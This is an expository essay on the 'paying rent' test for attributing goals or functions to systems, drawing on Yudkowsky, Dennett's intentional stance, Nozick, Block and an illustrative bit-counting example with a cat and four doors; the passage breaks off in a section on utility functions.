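# The "paying rent" test for interpreting systems as having goals or functions

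## What it means for an interpretation to pay rent

The phrase "paying rent" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, which explains how to tell a belief about the world from a mere form of words. The essay concerns beliefs in general and does not discuss goals or functions. Other people later borrowed the phrase to ask whether anyone gains by describing a cat as wanting food, or a stone as wanting to lie still. The test can be applied to such descriptions, but it needs an extra part before it gives definite answers.

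### The test for beliefs

Yudkowsky starts from the old puzzle of whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. One person says yes because the air vibrates, and another says no because no brain processes anything auditory. Yudkowsky asks what each expects to observe. Both expect to find the tree lying in the same place. If they had left a sound recorder beside it, both would expect to hear the same thing on playback, and they would also expect the same recording of anyone's brain activity. They disagree about the word "sound", but this doesn't change what either expects to observe.

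Yudkowsky's next example is a literature student whose professor teaches her that Wulky Wilkinsen, an invented novelist, is a "retropositional" author, and that the "alienated resublimation" in his books proves it. The professor can explain resublimation only as something typical of retropositional authors. The student can now repeat both statements in a quiz, but she has no better idea what the next page of a Wilkinsen novel will contain. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" because they are connected to each other but not to any expected experience. One reader commented that his target is the student, not the label. A critic who knew how retropositional novels differ from others would have expectations about what the books contain, so the same sentence can pay rent for one person and not for another.

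Phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought caused fire, fails the test less obviously. The belief was linked to an experience, such as watching a campfire, but in Yudkowsky's account, believers always made the link afterwards, attributing whatever the fire did to phlogiston. He therefore recommends asking what a belief forbids. Someone who thinks a vital force explains why living things are alive should be able to name an event that would prove her wrong. Yudkowsky admits to simplifying the history, and eighteenth-century chemists did draw expectations from phlogiston. They were embarrassed that metals gain weight when burned, because they held that a burning metal loses phlogiston.

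A belief can pay rent even if it is about something people cannot see. Suppose a woman stands on a tall building beside a clock and drops a bowling ball. To predict on which tick she will hear the crash, she needs two beliefs that are not themselves expectations of any experience: that falling bodies accelerate at 9.8 metres per second per second, and that the building is about 120 metres high. A body that falls from rest for t seconds covers ½ × 9.8 × t² metres, so the ball falls for just under five seconds. If the second hand is at 12 when she lets go, she expects the crash when it reaches 1. Nobody observes the figure 9.8 directly. It pays rent by helping to predict when she will hear the crash, which it can do only in combination with the height. The same is true of goals: "The cat wants food" implies nothing about where the cat will go until someone adds where the food is and that the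 cat can find it.

The idea is much older than the phrase. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, proposed in 1878 that our conception of a thing is our conception of its practical effects. For example, to call something hard is to expect that most other things will not scratch it. William James, in lectures of 1906 and 1907, asked what "cash-value" a belief has. He also described a camping party's dispute over whether a man who circles a tree goes round a squirrel that keeps to the far side of the trunk. James answered that it depends on what one practically means by "going round", the same kind of answer given to the falling-tree question a century later.

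### The charge of verificationism

An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that it restated verificationism. The logical positivists, a movement centred in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, held that a statement outside logic and mathematics has no literal meaning if no possible observation could bear on it. The doctrine failed, and according to *Logical Positivism*, a page of notes on the movement, each new version of the principle risked being vague, rejecting everything interesting, or accepting anything at all. If the rent test were the same principle, it would presumably fail too, and nobody could trust it to accept the cat's goal and reject the stone's.

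Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he holds a correspondence theory of truth, on which a belief is true if it matches the world. He granted that, in principle, many beliefs are true even though he has no evidence for them. The problem, he said, is practical, because false beliefs without evidence so outnumber true ones that no one could pick out the true ones.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008). Suppose someone sends a photon into empty space, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries it beyond any possible contact with Earth. Yudkowsky still believes the photon exists, because well-supported laws of physics imply that it does, and a rule that photons vanish once out of reach would be an extra law that needed justifying. He calls this belief in the "implied" invisible. He contrasts it with belief in the "additional" invisible, such as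 a speck of dust that the photon hits on its way out, when nobody has any reason to think the speck is there.

Yudkowsky's essay "No Logical Positivist I", from August 2008, considers a harder case, a chocolate cake that forms in the centre of the Sun and dissolves again without a trace. No experiment could detect the cake, but Yudkowsky counts the claim that it existed as meaningful and almost certainly false. Some readers thought he was arguing against a straw man, because the positivists also accepted statements that follow logically from testable ones. A commenter in *Seq Rerun No Logical Positivist I*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, doubted that even A. J. Ayer, the movement's best-known British advocate, would have called the claim meaningless. *This Territory Does Not Exist* (2020) instead rejects Yudkowsky's position and defends a strong verificationism. On that view,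 physicists may keep using a model that includes the photon, but saying that the photon "really exists" adds nothing.

Yudkowsky's wording in 2007 leans towards the positivists. He calls the student's opinion about Wilkinsen "The belief, if you can call it that". *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012) ties meaning to a truth-condition, some way the world could be that would make the belief true or false, and a belief can have a truth-condition even if no one can test it. This disagreement matters less for interpretations than it may seem, because one can use the rent test as a rule about which descriptions to keep, without any theory of meaning. Karl Popper similarly offered falsifiability as a way to identify scientific claims, not meaningful ones, according to *Logical positivism*, a text on a University of Pittsburgh website.

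On this reading of the test, "the stone wants to stay" is intelligible and could conceivably be true, but there is no reason to believe it. Yudkowsky's distinction between implied and additional invisibles also applies. A sleeping cat shows no sign of wanting anything, but a model that has correctly predicted its behavior at mealtimes implies that it would still go for food if it woke up hungry. The sleeping cat's goal is therefore an implied invisible, while the stone's wish is an additional one.

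### Why an interpretation needs a baseline

An interpretation in terms of goals, functions or oughts often gives a second description of a system that already has one, whereas phlogiston and the acceleration of falling bodies are additions to an account of the world. Someone who says that a cat wants food need not think that a complete physiology of the cat would leave anything out. If asked what she expects to see because of her interpretation, she could easily say "whatever the cat does", but that answer is useless. She has to show that the interpretation leads her to expect something that the plainer description, the baseline, did not.

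Whether an interpretation pays rent therefore depends heavily on the observer. An observer who knew the position of every molecule in the cat, and could compute what follows, would gain no new predictions by saying that the cat "wants" something. No such observer exists, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett based much of his case for attributing goals on how doing so helps the rest of us predict behavior.

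Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay argued over whether pure mathematics pays rent, given that a theorem adds no fact to the axioms from which it follows. One held that all of it does. Someone who works out that 3² + 4² = 5² will expect a certain method of laying out right angles to work, which she did not expect before, even though the axioms already implied it. Others found this argument too generous, since it seems to justify any statement that might be useful one day. The example still shows how a description can contain no new fact and yet change what a limited reasoner expects. Attributing a goal to a cat may likewise add nothing to the physical facts about the cat but change what an observer expects it to do.

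A weak baseline can also make an interpretation look better than it is. If the baseline assumes that a stone might turn up anywhere, almost any claim about the stone will seem informative. The fair baseline is the best description without goals that the same observer could actually use.

### Prediction, explanation and control

Suppose a cat faces four doors, and before each trial a researcher puts food behind one of them at random. An interpretation of the cat can improve on the baseline in three ways. The simplest is prediction, where the interpretation leads the observer to give what happens next a higher probability than the baseline did.

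An interpretation adds explanation if it answers a question that the baseline leaves open, usually about what something is for, and the answer commits the observer to predictions about circumstances nobody has yet seen. If we say that a cat went left to get food, we imply that it would have gone right if the food had been on the right, and might not have bothered if it had just eaten. Without such implications, the explanation could fit any outcome, as phlogiston could, because if the cat had gone right we would say that it must have wanted to go right.

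Controlling a system requires knowing what to change to get a different outcome. Suppose the researcher switches on a lamp above whichever door hides the food. "The cat goes to the lit door" and "the cat goes for the food" then predict the same choice in every trial. But someone who wants the cat to go to door 4 would need to move the lamp if the first description is right and the food if the second is.

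Explanation and control both involve prediction. A claim about what the cat would have done, or will do if someone interferes, is a prediction about a trial that nobody has run, and running the trial would test it. So it seems right to count all three as rent.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers would go further and count any kind of usefulness as rent. A belief can comfort the person who holds it, make other people like her or give her the confidence to finish a job, and it is not obvious why only accuracy should count. This view has some merit. One early commenter on the essay pointed out that most beliefs serve decisions, and that a belief can affect what a person experiences without affecting anything she decides. This is partly why control belongs among the gains.

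The comfort an interpretation brings does not count as rent. Another commenter noticed that Wilkinsen's student has one belief that probably does pay rent, which is that she will lose marks if she leaves out "retropositional". But that belief is about the exam, and it holds whether or not the label fits the novels. Similarly, a lonely owner may feel better for thinking that her pet rock enjoys her company. She may be right to predict that the thought will cheer her up, but that is a prediction about herself, not the rock. If benefits like this counted, they would count for any object that someone could grow fond of, and we could no longer use the paying rent test to distinguish cats from rocks. Gains in control are different because they disappear when the interpretation is wrong. An owner who moves the food to get her cat to move finds out within a minute whether it works.

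### The cat and the four doors in numbers

We can measure the gain in bits. If an observer gives an outcome probability p and it occurs, she needs log₂(1/p) bits to record it. She needs 0 bits if she was certain of the outcome, 1 bit if she gave it a probability of 1/2, and 2 bits if she gave it 1/4. The better description of a system is the one under which the whole record takes fewer bits.

Say that the cat goes through twenty trials and picks the food door in eighteen of them. (All the figures here are invented.) The first observer has no idea what moves the cat and gives every door a probability of 1/4. Each choice costs her 2 bits and the record costs 40. The second uses a goal model, meaning a model that predicts what a system does by assuming that it acts to bring about some outcome, here getting the food. Her model gives 0.9 to the food door and 1/30 to each of the other three. A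 right choice costs her log₂(1/0.9), or 0.152 bits, and a wrong one costs log₂(30), or 4.907 bits. The record comes to

18 × 0.152 + 2 × 4.907 ≈ 12.55 bits.

She has to subtract something from the saving of about 27 bits, because food was one of many goals she might have named, and an observer who is free to choose the goal after seeing the record can usually find one that fits. If her list held sixteen goals at the outset, all equally likely, each had a prior probability of 1/16, and naming one takes log₂(16), or 4 bits. Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* applies the same reasoning to physical theories. A theory that takes 100 bits to write down has about 2¹⁰⁰ rivals of the same length, so it needs roughly 100 bits of evidence to stand out among them. An observer who tuned the figure of 0.9 after seeing the record would also have to subtract a few more bits. The net gain is 40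 − 12.55 − 4, or about 23 bits, which means that the record favours the goal model over the baseline by more than ten million to one.

The goal model could have done worse than the baseline. It saves 1.85 bits each time the cat chooses right and loses 2.91 each time it chooses wrong, so the cat must be right at least fourteen times in twenty for the model to save more bits than it takes to name the goal. A cat that picked doors at random would be right about five times, which would leave the goal model some 38 bits behind. A trivial interpretation can't fail in this way, because an observer could fit it to anything the system did.

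An observer who says that a resting stone "stays" might assign a probability of 0.99 to finding it in the same place each time she looks. If she looks twenty times and the stone never moves, her record takes 0.29 bits to encode. A second observer, who says "it wants to stay", has no grounds for a different probability, so her record takes the same number of bits. Her interpretation saves nothing, and naming the wish from a list of sixteen takes 4 bits, so her net result is minus 4 bits.

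That result depends on the baseline. If the comparison were with an observer who thought the stone equally likely to turn up in any of four places, the stone's wish would show a net gain of nearly 36 bits, far more than the cat's goal. The cat's goal needs an equally strict comparison. If the researcher had always put the food behind door 3, a habit, "it goes to door 3", would predict as well as the goal and take only 2 bits to name, because there are four doors. The goal's net gain would then be 2 bits lower than the habit's. We can distinguish a goal from a habit in the record only because the food moves at random.

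| System | Baseline | Cost of baseline (bits) | Cost of goal model, including 4 for the name (bits) | Net gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, food placed at random | Any door is equally likely | 40 | 16.55 | 23.45 |
| Cat, food always behind door 3 | "It goes to door 3" | 14.55 | 16.55 | −2 |
| Cat, food placed at random | "It goes to the door with food, nine times in ten" | 16.55 | 16.55 | 0 |
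| Stone | "It stays" | 0.29 | 4.29 | −4 |
| Stone | Any of four places is equally likely | 40 | 4.29 | 35.71 |

A determined critic will aim for the zero in the table. She says only that the cat goes to whichever door has food behind it nine times in ten, without mentioning a goal. If food is one of sixteen features of the room that she could have picked, her rule scores exactly the same as the goal model on these twenty trials.

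The difference between the goal model and the critic's rule has to come from other trials. Suppose the researcher bolts the doors, opens four tunnels, one of which leads to the food, and gives the cat time to explore them. The critic's rule covers only doors, so she must either return to 2 bits a trial or add a second rule, which takes more bits to describe. The goal model already covers tunnels, and if the cat does as well as before, it saves about 1.4 bits per trial on average. This matches what Yudkowsky says of physics, where each new law makes a theory more complex but more stars that obey the old laws do not. The critic can widen her rule to cover tunnels, levers, closed cupboards and cats that have just eaten, but then it is hard to see what she avoids by declining to call it a goal.

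How much a goal model helps also depends on what the observer knows. If she doesn't know where the food is, the model doesn't help her predict the cat, because all the doors are again equally likely to her. But she can use the model to infer where the food is from what the cat does. When the cat settles on door 2, her probability that the food is behind it rises from 0.25 to 0.9, and she can open the door to check. Researchers have published more careful formal measures of goal-directedness, but these also require choosing what to compare a goal model with.

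### The test applied to itself

A score of minus 4 reads like an instruction to stop talking about what the stone wants, and an instruction is a claim about what people ought to do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who has argued that every claim about what is the case relies on some claim about what ought to be, was challenged by a critic who could not see how her ought claims were useful to anyone. She answered that saying people should discuss only what constrains their expectations is itself an ought claim. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had asked a similar question, whether the belief that beliefs should not float is itself a floating belief.

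One person in that discussion replied, partly in jest, that anyone who voices floating beliefs on the forum can expect to lose points. The same person then gave two better answers. The first was that the rule does forbid something, since a belief with no link to experience will not help its holder navigate the world. The second was to treat the rule as a definition of a proper belief. Defenders of verificationism have taken a similar line about their own principle. According to a commenter in the LessWrong thread, the standard answer is that it is a logical principle, no more open to verification than an axiom of set theory.

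The definition seems the weaker answer, because anyone can reject a definition. The other answer makes the test conditional. People who want to know what will happen should not put effort into descriptions that don't change their expectations. This claim can be tested against evidence like any other. If all Wilkinsen's student has learnt about him is that he is "retropositional", she should do no better than chance at picking out his passage from four unsigned ones.

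Taylor is still right that the test applies to a person only if they care what will happen. But her point doesn't change the stone's score of minus 4, because an observer who chooses descriptions by this rule is following an ought that belongs to the observer, not the stone.

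## Dennett's case for attributing goals

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) proposed something close to the rent test 36 years before Yudkowsky's essay. Dennett calls a system intentional if we can explain and predict its behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This definition leaves open whether the system "really" has any. Ten years later he went further, claiming that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. He calls the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent the intentional stance. He introduced it by comparing it with two other strategies someone might use against a chess computer.

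### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose a woman is playing against a chess computer and wants to predict its reply to her next move. She could take the physical stance, which means predicting from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. She would have to trace the electrical energy from her keystroke through every component until the reply came out. This should work in principle for a machine in any condition, including a broken one. But a computer has too many parts for anyone to do the calculation, so people mostly take the physical stance towards computers when something simple has gone wrong, such as when the machine isn't plugged in.

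From the design stance, she works from the machine's program and ignores what the machine is made of. If she knows the instructions, she can follow them herself and arrive at the same move. She can treat the machine as a set of parts that generate strategies and test their consequences, or go down to individual transistors and switches, but at every level she assumes that each part does its job, and her prediction fails if one doesn't. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but they would have to go back to physics to predict what it would do if pumped full of liquid helium.

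By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. If a woman is playing against one, her best hope of predicting its move is to work out which move would be best for it and expect it to play that. This is the intentional stance. She needs to know the program's goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, the rules that constrain it, and the information it has. That information may include facts about her. If the program has a record that she cannot see four moves ahead, its best move may be one she would otherwise have ruled out.

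She takes more risks with this method than she would if she worked from the program itself. Her prediction can be wrong even if every part of the machine works, because she has also assumed that its program is good enough to find the best move. She may be mistaken about the machine's goals or information. There may be no single best move, or she may not play well enough to find it.

But a prediction can be useful without picking out one move. Dennett observes that a typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them. If there are thirty legal moves and she can narrow them to six equally likely ones, she saves log₂(30/6), or about 2.3 bits, each time the machine plays one of the six. (In practice she should keep back a little probability for the other twenty-four, in case the program is worse than she thinks.)

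A person playing chess against a computer can speak of its beliefs or of its "information-store" without changing her calculation. Dennett regards the choice of stance as purely practical. The player can always refuse to treat the computer as if it had goals, "and accept its checkmates". She can also take the design stance if she wants to improve the program, or the physical stance if she has to repair the machine.

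### The lectern and the thermostat

*True Believers*, which began as a lecture, uses a lectern to raise the same problem as the stone that supposedly wants to stay. We could treat the lectern as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. Such an agent would stay put, as the lectern does. If this successful prediction makes the lectern an intentional system, then everything is one.

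Dennett rejects the attribution because it gives us no predictive power that we did not have before. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we tailored its belief and desire to fit. With people we have rules to work from. We start by assuming that they have true beliefs about whatever they have been in a position to notice and that they want things like food, comfort and freedom from pain. If we want to attribute a false belief or a strange desire, we need a special story about how they came by it. These rules tell us what to expect before the person acts. No rule tells us that a lectern should prefer the centre of civilization to the doorway, and if it had rolled to the doorway we would have said that it wanted to be there. (Other writers have since shown how to tailor a goal, in the form of a utility function, to any behavior at all.)

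The same verdict applied to the claim that a stone wants to stay where it is. It is less clear why a thermostat should be treated differently from the stone, since an engineer can understand a thermostat completely without mentioning beliefs. Dennett calls the intentional interpretation of a thermostat "a handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people with little mechanical aptitude. Still, he accepts the thermostat as a minimal case. We can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room has reached the temperature it "wants", and he is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires.

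Dennett then strips these beliefs of most of their content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with different attachments the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that it takes something to be too high or too low and responds accordingly. Its "belief" is about a particular boiler only because someone has connected the thermostat to that boiler.

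Suppose we give a thermostat an eye that can recognize shivering people and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and let it choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to find another job that the same mechanism could do, until in practice the only interpretation that fits is that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" on the way at which real beliefs begin. Even the simplest thermostat differs from the lectern because it uses feedback control.

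Elsewhere, Dennett also applies the intentional stance to clams and to apple trees, which he describes as cautious about concluding that spring has come. He mentions an electrician who told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, so you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path. Dennett says that the strategy works in such cases "at least a little bit". But someone who knows how current flows would get the same advice from physics. Attributing a desire to lightning therefore passes the "paying rent" test only for someone who doesn't know the physics, which makes it look as if having a goal depends on who is watching.

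### What the Martian misses

The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this point against Dennett. He imagined Martians who were such good physicists that they could predict everything we do by calculating the motions of particles. They would know days in advance what ink marks would record the closing prices on Wall Street. They would see us as engineers see thermostats, so it seems that from their point of view we would have no beliefs or desires.

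Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks why we should not always prefer chemical explanations of behavior, which are deeper and potentially more precise. He notes that Dennett sometimes relies on the answer that we often don't know the chemical explanation. That answer doesn't work here, because the Martians do know it.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. He could have dialled with a different finger or used different words, or another broker could have made the call, without affecting what happened next in the market. If the Martians don't see that all these different motions are ways of placing the same order, they have not understood the market. Similarly, someone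 who knew every atom of one spark plug, but didn't know that other kinds would work in the same socket, would not have understood the engine.

A Martian could answer that he can calculate the alternatives too. If the broker had used his thumb, the Martian could have used physics to predict the same effect on the market. This seems right, so the Martian need not get any individual prediction wrong. But he lacks the general rule that covers all the cases, and so he can't quickly tell which changes to the phone call would matter. If he noticed that rule, he would have discovered what we call an order for shares.

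Dennett also imagines a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. They hear her say that her husband is coming home within the hour with the boss for dinner, and that he should pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating every turn of the journey, including the braking that prevents a collision at an intersection five miles away. He can't see how the human made the same prediction with so little information.

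When Dennett gave the lecture in Oxford, a member of the audience objected that the Martian could include the human in his calculations, so the human's prediction would not surprise him. Dennett agreed, but he thought the Martian would still be baffled that a lump of matter with no contact with the car could produce a true sentence about where it would stop. He also admitted that the story is flawed, because a Martian who competes against a human is already treating the human as someone with beliefs and a desire to win.

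### When a pattern is real

If the Martian overlooks a pattern, the pattern must exist whether or not anyone sees it. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what this means using pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows a row of bars, to which he adds different amounts of random noise. Sending someone a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. According to Dennett, the picture contains a real pattern if some description of it takes fewer bits, even if nobody has thought of that description. He takes this from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defines a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series.

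The shorter description has to list the exceptions. If the noise reverses each dot independently with a probability of 1 in 100, recording which dots it reversed takes about 73 bits on average, so "bars, with these exceptions" is far shorter than 900 bits. If the probability is 1 in 4, the exceptions take about 730 bits, and the description is still shorter. If it is 1 in 2, they take all 900, and mentioning the bars only makes the description longer. Dennett concludes that the bars are not a real pattern in his noisiest picture, even though the same program printed all the pictures.

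He also rules out shortening the descriptions by simply naming the pictures. Someone who labelled the six pictures A to F could send any of them as a single letter, but a general system of names would have to cover every possible arrangement of 900 dots, so it would need names up to 900 bits long. For the same reason, the cat's goal model needed 4 bits to name food.

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to connect dots with goals. The game is played on a grid of cells, each either on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is at the next step, a cell with exactly three will be on, and every other cell will be off. An observer who sees the whole grid can predict every later state perfectly from this rule. She can also save work by looking for larger shapes, such as the "glider", a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the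 grid. She can predict where a glider will go without calculating any cells, but she will be wrong if it hits debris.

Mathematicians have proved that a configuration in the Game of Life could act as a universal computer, which can run any program. A self-reproducing version would take up about 10¹³ cells, or a screen some three kilometres across. Dennett imagines such a configuration playing chess against itself. An observer could in principle predict its next move by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or she could work out White's best move. She already knows all the physics of this small world, so the goal model pays rent by sparing her a calculation too large to carry out, rather than by making up for missing information.

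The criterion still does not justify attributing a wish to the lectern, because doing so, as with the stone, only makes the description "it stays" longer. A critic might achieve compression through a convoluted scheme for reading goals into physical states. Tyler Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion that would help against this objection, under which a system is a good instance of a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern.

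### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky's essay "Belief in Intelligence", from October 2008, describes a case in which attributing a goal doesn't help predict the next move. Yudkowsky believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster. But he is too weak a player to see how their moves would differ in a given position, so he would guess that either of them would play the best move Yudkowsky himself could find. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore does not change which move he expects, and one might think it pays no rent.

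Yudkowsky expects the game to end in one of the huge number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov. A draw or a win for Mr. G would count against this prediction. He gives the similar example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether she will turn left or right at any intersection, and he doesn't need to know where they started, but he is confident that they will arrive in time for his flight. To predict this, he has to know what his friend wants and believe that she can find the way. A test that scored only predictions of the next move or turn would therefore undervalue attributing goals to Kasparov and the friend.

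Some readers replied that we can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine without knowing its path, yet nobody thinks gravity is trying to get it there. A better answer to this than the one first given is that the friend finds another way to the airport if someone closes a road, whereas the ball comes to rest somewhere else if someone blocks the hole. The first answer was that we could work out where the ball would end up from the chance of it going left or right at each bumper, but with Kasparov we also need to know that he is trying to win. This isn't quite right, because we could also work out Kasparov's chances of winning if we knew the exact probability of every move he might make in every position. We can't work them out from Yudkowsky's own rough guesses, because those are the same for both players.

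A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, asked whether a coin would count as an intelligent optimizer and doubted that it matters whether each step is unpredictable. The doubt seems justified. Nobody can predict a single toss, but everyone expects about half of a thousand tosses to land heads. Unpredictable steps are not in themselves evidence of a goal. They only show that an observer who can predict the outcome must be basing her prediction on something other than the steps.

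### Whether goals depend on the observer

In 1971 Dennett held that something is an intentional system only relative to an observer and the method she uses to predict it. A thermostat would then seem to have beliefs relative to an owner who predicts it by attributing beliefs, but not relative to an engineer who predicts it from its design. By 1981 Dennett was trying to discourage this reading, which he admitted he had sometimes invited. He now said that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is a perfectly objective fact.

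This reply answers only part of the objection. A goal model predicts the same number of the thermostat's actions no matter who uses it, but the owner and the engineer have different baselines, so the model can pay rent for one and not the other. This need not make rent a matter of opinion. Whether a person can reach a shelf depends on her height, but she can still be wrong about whether she can reach it.

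jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, accepts that being an agent is relative in this way. The essay, which appeared on a forum for research on AI safety, argues that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, although there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance works for a given observer. One commenter on jbkjr's essay, Gordon Seidoh Worley, thought that the same is true of whether anything is anything. Another, dxu, objected that this confuses what we can know with what is the case. Even if nobody could ever be certain that the sky is blue, it would not follow that the sky has no color. Dennett can agree with dxu, because his view needs there to be facts about which predictions come true.

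A harder problem is that two observers might have different goal models of the same person that work equally well. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each predict what a woman called Ella will do. They mostly agree, but sometimes only Brown is right and sometimes only Jones is, and each treats his own failures as noise. They might even disagree about whether Ella will take her own life. If neither predicts better in the long run, and neither can find a way to improve his model, Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs and desires.

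Some interpretations are still better than others. Dennett points out that astrologers have only got rich by selling their predictions, whereas Brown and Jones can both make money by betting on theirs.

### Block's look-up table

Another objection is that behavior is not enough. Ned Block points out that the same series of motions might be throwing if it had one mental cause and a dance to get rid of ants if it had another. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argues that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, and yet only one of them might be intelligent, because they process information differently.

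His example is a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers list every conversation that could take place in an hour and keep those in which the machine's side sounds like a sensible person. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and sends the next line. The judge could not tell it from an intelligent person, but it only looks up strings of text. A chess computer of the same kind would store a good reply for every position. By assuming that it is trying to win, we could predict its moves as well as we can predict those of a program that looks ahead.

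In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine is not intelligent, but he thinks this is because of its linguistic behavior rather than its inner process. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone with romantic poetry that another person is whispering to him, because the machine also only delivers lines that other people have prepared.

Nobody could build the machine, but Block's claim is about what is possible in principle, so the size of the table does not refute it. If a judge made only a hundred remarks in the hour and chose each from only ten possibilities, the table would need to cover 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett makes a related point about brains, which are finite and fast and so must use some compact way of representing the world. These limits explain why we can usually assume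 that a good conversationalist is not a look-up table.

Dennett's reply would have to distinguish two claims. The first is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in what a system does. The second is that something inside the system has roughly the same structure as that pattern, for example a separate state for each belief. He considers the first claim beyond doubt for people and the second a reasonable hypothesis. The first could be true of Block's machine while the second is false.

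Dennett had already said in 1971 that attributing beliefs and desires leaves intelligence unexplained. He was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say 35. The bet is safe because mathematicians can multiply and will usually want to give the right answer, but we would learn nothing about how they multiply by winning it. He calls such attributions loans of intelligence, which a theorist must eventually repay by finding a mechanism.

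A proponent of the rent test can therefore accept much of what Block says. For someone playing against the chess table, attributing the goal of winning pays as much rent as it would with any other program that made the same moves. It is much less useful to someone who wants to change how the machine plays. In an ordinary chess program, lowering the value assigned to a queen could change its play in thousands of positions. The table has no such value, and changing one entry changes only one reply. But if having a goal requires more than being predictable, as Block thinks intelligence does, then a goal model could pay rent on a system that has no goals.

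### Whether the stance works in new circumstances

Dennett thought the intentional stance predicts behavior especially well when circumstances change. Suppose a researcher trains a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, and then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned a fixed series of movements, as a strict behaviorist might say, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. Someone who thinks the mouse wants food, and that it believes pressing the bar will bring food, would expect a fifth step.

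A behaviorist could say instead that the mouse had learned to get the bar down, not to make a particular series of movements. Dennett answers with the example of a person who has been rewarded for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures. If the person had learned to choose the longer one, he would be immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. Dennett predicts that the person will choose the one that looks longer. The best prediction comes from what the person believes about the lengths, even when he is wrong.

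Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned in the comments on jbkjr's essay whether the stance can support predictions of this kind. He was thinking of the argument that a future AI system might cause a catastrophe because it has the wrong goal. If "it has a goal" means only that a goal model has predicted the system's behavior so far, Shah thought we would need some other reason to expect the model to work in a situation unlike any we have observed, such as knowledge of how the system works inside or of what its training tends to produce.

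jbkjr replied that we can require a goal model to predict behavior in new circumstances before we accept it. To build one that does, we would have to make assumptions about how the system works, but these assumptions would explain why the model succeeds and would not replace the definition of an agent. Shah agreed. Another commenter, Chris_Leong, described a metal ball that moves as if it had a goal because a magnet is controlling it. Anyone who knew about the magnet would expect the ball's apparent goal to vanish when someone took the magnet away, but an observer who had only watched the ball would have no reason to.

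Dennett expects the stance to work because natural selection has designed animals to respond appropriately to common events in their environment. This covers the mouse, since mice have always had to reach food at different distances, but it gives less support to predictions about a mouse in conditions that no mouse has ever met. Similarly, a chess player can reasonably expect a computer to keep seeking checkmate in a new position only if she assumes that its program evaluates new positions in the same way as old ones.

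## The charge that anything can be given a goal

Dennett refused to credit the lectern with a wish to stay where it was, because he had made the wish up to match what the lectern was already doing. A sceptic could say the same about every goal. If anyone can make up a wish for a lectern, perhaps people who say that a cat wants food are doing the same thing with more conviction. Her argument has three premises:

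- Every system fits some goal, whatever the system does.
- If every system fits some goal, we learn nothing about a system by learning that it fits one.
- Someone who says that a system has a goal means only that some goal fits it.

If all three premises are true, we learn nothing from being told that a system has a goal. The conclusion doesn't follow without the last premise, which is easy to overlook because it seems only to define the word "goal".

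### Utility functions made to fit

Decision theorists describe what someone wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that person prefers. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms will choose as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. People who break the axioms can accept a series of trades that is certain to lose them money. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap. If she starts with an apple, three swaps bring her back to an apple and leave her three cents poorer.

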